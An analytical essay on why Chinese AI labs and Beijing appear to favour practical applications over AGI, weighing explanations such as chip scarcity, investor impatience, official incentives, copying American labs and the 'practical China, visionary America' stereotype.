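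Anthropic has accused three Chinese labs, including DeepSeek, of copying its models directly through large-scale distillation. Brookings thinks this explains only part of their progress, because Chinese labs also publish detailed reports of real innovations. Yang Zhilin, for example, said Moonshot's Kimi Linear design beat the standard method on long tasks while running six to ten times as fast. American companies copy Chinese models too. Graylin recalls that the coding company Cursor claimed to have trained its own advanced model, which turned out to be an adapted version of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

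The main weakness of this explanation is that following American labs doesn't necessarily lead to applications. If those labs build AI that improves itself, their followers will try to build it too, as Zhipu is already doing. Following saves money, but it makes little sense to anyone who thinks the first country to reach AGI will dominate forever. It is a sensible strategy only for people who expect to have time to catch up, and Chan finds that many in China do. At AGI-Next, Yang Qiang of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology said that the internet began in America, but China soon caught up and produced a world-leading app in WeChat.

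Yao also suggested that the difference may be partly because Chinese labs started some of this work in 2023, a year after OpenAI. Chinese researchers may therefore become more adventurous as they gain experience.

### Different ideas about AI

In the United States, Sheehan told Thompson, AGI "has always been the anchor" for how people see AI. In his account, Americans ask whether AGI is close whenever an AI system causes an accident or solves a famous maths problem. He thinks China's leaders instead treat AI as one way to improve many industries and judge new evidence "without the conclusion in mind".

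The first half of this contrast fits the documents well, but the second half is too generous to Beijing. Chinese officials also fit new evidence into a story of their own, about industrial upgrading and national strength. After DeepSeek's success in early 2025, the government's work report promised wider use of large models, along with AI phones and computers. An American lab might have seen the same success as a step towards AGI.

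Jordan Schneider, who founded ChinaTalk, thinks science fiction shaped the people building AI in the West. In his view, they read as children about wonderful societies with advanced AI, in novels such as Iain M. Banks's *The Player of Games*, and now believe they are building them. Schneider calls this "sort of a hot take". It may well be true of some founders, but it is hard to test. China also has popular science fiction, including Liu Cixin's *The Three-Body Problem*, so the explanation would have to depend on which futures people read about and whether they wanted to live in them.

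Yao's employer seems to have shaped his priorities more than the ideas he brought with him did. If ideas were the main cause, people should keep their priorities when they change employers, but Yao left OpenAI and now promotes applications at Tencent. One of his examples is a chatbot that gives better answers to "What should I eat today?" because it knows the weather and what the user's spouse likes. He is still interested in very capable AI.

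Chinese researchers and founders do not generally doubt AGI either. In the 2016 survey, the Chinese respondents expected human-level machines decades sooner than the Americans did. Yang Zhilin has called AGI "the only meaningful thing to do in the next 10 years", according to ChinaTalk. Sheehan's contrast therefore fits political leaders best, and he limits part of it to them.

Circumstances may also shape ideas about AI, in America as well as in China. Qian argues that each country imagines the kind of AI it is best equipped to build, so America's plentiful chips may have encouraged its labs' faith in self-improving software, much as China's factories encouraged its interest in embodied AI.

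### AGI research that looks like applications

Chinese labs may be doing more AGI research than their public statements suggest. The state often supports projects that use its vocabulary, so labs have a reason to present AGI research as part of AI Plus, as the Shanghai Innovation Institute did in 2025.

The new Five-Year Plan makes such descriptions easy. Straight after the clause about exploring paths to general AI, it calls for "high-value application scenarios to drive model deployment and iterative improvement" (Qian's translation). A lab that wants to train agents on difficult work in a hospital or factory could honestly describe the project as an application or as a step towards AGI. This is the strongest support for the Jamestown Foundation's argument that Beijing is combining adoption and AGI rather than choosing between them.

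People from AGI companies also adapt what they say to the occasion. Panellists at the Davos session on AI Plus, where Gong Ke spoke, broadly agreed that China doesn't treat AI as a race centred on AGI, according to Geopolitechs. Digital Watch's *China’s AI+ Economy* lists Moonshot's president, Yutong Zhang, among the speakers at what appears to be the same session. Moonshot's stated goal is AGI. Zhang may simply have been discussing national policy, but the panel alone would give a poor idea of Moonshot's aims.

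However, few Chinese companies seem to feel much need to hide an interest in AGI. Founders constantly talk about it in public, and Chan argues that Beijing would probably stop them if it wanted to conceal such work. Zhipu's chief executive has said on a podcast that the company started in order to find out what AGI is, not simply to make money. Thompson reports that Chinese researchers are also publishing more papers on "L5" AI, which could direct its own improvement without people.

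Companies can also overstate their interest in AGI, as when one that sells ordinary software talks about it to attract investors. Official language can't explain how labs use their chips. If Alibaba had been hiding a large AGI project behind its cloud business, Lin would have had less reason to complain that customers took most of the computing power.

### What more chips or money would change

The six explanations give different answers about what would happen if shortages ended:

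| Explanation | If chips became plentiful | If money became plentiful |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce chips | Labs would do much more research and train larger models | Little change unless the money could buy chips |
| Impatient investors and weak sales | Labs would still need products to sell | Labs could put research before products |
| Official rewards | More chips would go to factories and public services | More subsidies would go to the same uses |
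| Following American labs | Labs would copy faster | Some labs could afford more failures |
| Different ideas | Little change | Little change |
| Official language | Labs would expand AGI research without necessarily changing how they describe it | The same |

China has come closer to a test of how money affects AI companies' priorities. In 2026 Zhipu and DeepSeek raised billions of dollars and put much of it towards bigger models and more computing power. This fits the argument about impatient investors, but the founders of both companies had wanted AGI all along. The evidence would be stronger if a company that had given up on frontier models, such as Kai-Fu Lee's 01.AI, went back to them once it could afford to.

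Funding from state banks probably also leads to more applications. In January 2025 the Bank of China announced 1 trillion yuan for AI over five years, or about $28 billion a year. ChinaTalk's Skeptic pointed out that the programme also covered robotics, new materials, biomanufacturing and the "low-altitude economy", which includes drones, and that state banks prefer mature technology to research that may fail.

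Nobody has yet seen what Chinese labs would do with plenty of chips. Li Guangmi, who moderated the AGI-Next panel, ended it by asking for more money and computing power so that young researchers could have chips for three to five years. He hoped China would then produce several scientists like Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist. His request suggests that some Chinese researchers would explore more if they could, although people who want chips have a reason to blame a shortage of them.

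Chinese AI companies might not copy the American approach even if they could buy enough chips. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), an account of the July conference in Shanghai where Xi spoke, describes China's adaptations to scarce computing as "increasingly durable". A company that has designed its models, software and prices around low computing costs has little reason to abandon them when more chips arrive. Tang Jie of Zhipu has made efficiency a research goal. At AGI-Next he called brute-force scaling "the dumbest way" to raise the limits of intelligence. The chip shortage gives him a reason to favor this view, but he could still hold it after the shortage ended.

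The government would probably still favor applications if chips were plentiful, because it favored them before the shortage began. The start-ups' priorities look much easier to change.

### American labs sell products too

OpenAI and Anthropic are a useful comparison for Chinese developers because they sell chatbots and coding agents to many of the same kinds of customers. Lin said at AGI-Next that he admired how closely Anthropic works with businesses, and that its finance products came out of conversations with clients. He had also heard from American companies that programmers used far more tokens than expected, but he hadn't yet seen that level of demand in China.

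Yao thought commercial success had made OpenAI less experimental, but he still considered it the company most likely to discover the next major method. So products can distract American labs too, without making them give up on AGI.

Companies differ in what they say their products are for. Anthropic and Zhipu both present revenue as a way to pay for better models. In AI Plus, the purpose is a more productive factory or a better hospital, and Tencent's view is similar.

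Any company can claim a purpose, so the claim needs checking against its choices. Suppose two companies each earn $1 billion from coding agents and spend all of it on the next model. One says it is pursuing AGI and the other says it is helping programmers. Their budgets would look identical until someone proposed a project that might lead to AGI but would never attract customers, or until one company turned down a profitable product because it would distract the researchers, as video generation would have done at DeepSeek.

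American investors make it easier for companies to pursue AGI, whereas ChinaTalk's Skeptic thought Chinese investors didn't believe in it enough to bet heavily. An investor who expects AGI in thirty years rather than four has to ask what the company will sell in the meantime. Chinese investors may therefore seem impatient partly because they expect AGI to take longer.

Not every American company shares the labs' forecast. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, what would happen if another company's models learned every job by working throughout the economy and combined what they had learned. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Microsoft’s CEO Satya Nadella says he doesn’t believe in AGI*, interprets his reply as disbelief, though it describes it as subtle. Microsoft still invested billions in OpenAI, so a company's spending on AGI may not reflect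 its chief executive's beliefs.

### Is "practical China, visionary America" a stereotype?

The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025) draws a simple contrast between China's "long-term developmental goals" and Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence. Bequelin calls this contrast an "often-repeated trope" but partly accepts it, because he takes the Chinese term for general AI in its modest sense.

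One objection to this contrast is that it treats each country as a single actor. Graylin makes this mistake in an otherwise useful comparison to the stag hunt, a game in which two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but each can catch a hare alone. He describes the United States as chasing the stag, superintelligence, by itself while China collects hares, the practical uses of AI. Yet in the same essay he insists that Chinese AI is not a monolith and that its labs compete with one another to survive. Some of those labs are pursuing superintelligence too.

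Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026) says that the idea of a race "flattens and oversimplifies" both countries' goals. The idea that only one of them is racing can also oversimplify those goals. American Affairs warns against assuming that China thinks as America does, but it describes American opinion on the path to AGI as uniform, which leaves out Nadella, Yann LeCun and the Trump officials who define winning as the spread of American technology.

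Yao, who has worked in both countries, said at AGI-Next that American labs may differ more from one another than from Chinese labs. He was talking about research culture, but the point also applies to labs' aims. On AGI, Liang has more in common with Anthropic's leaders than with Tencent's, and Nadella would probably agree with much of AI Plus. A lab's owners and customers are a better guide to what it will do than its country.

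The stereotype of China as practical can also be condescending. American Affairs attributes some of the American surprise at DeepSeek to the "persistent myth" that Chinese companies only copy, and calling them "practical" can be a polite way of repeating that myth. The word can also flatter China by suggesting that its leaders are too sensible to want something dangerous.

A narrower version of the contrast is accurate. In the mid-2020s, the Chinese government set target dates for adopting AI but none for achieving AGI, and American investors put far more money than Chinese investors into companies that promised AGI. These differences in policy and finance are weak evidence of national character or of what Chinese researchers want.

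China's focus on applications could change, though anyone who regards practicality as a Chinese trait has little reason to prepare for that. In a December 2025 remark quoted by Qian, the American policy analyst Dean Ball said he was thankful China didn't seem very AGI-pilled. He worried that if it became so later, it would have to pay more to catch up, and that the results could be dangerous.
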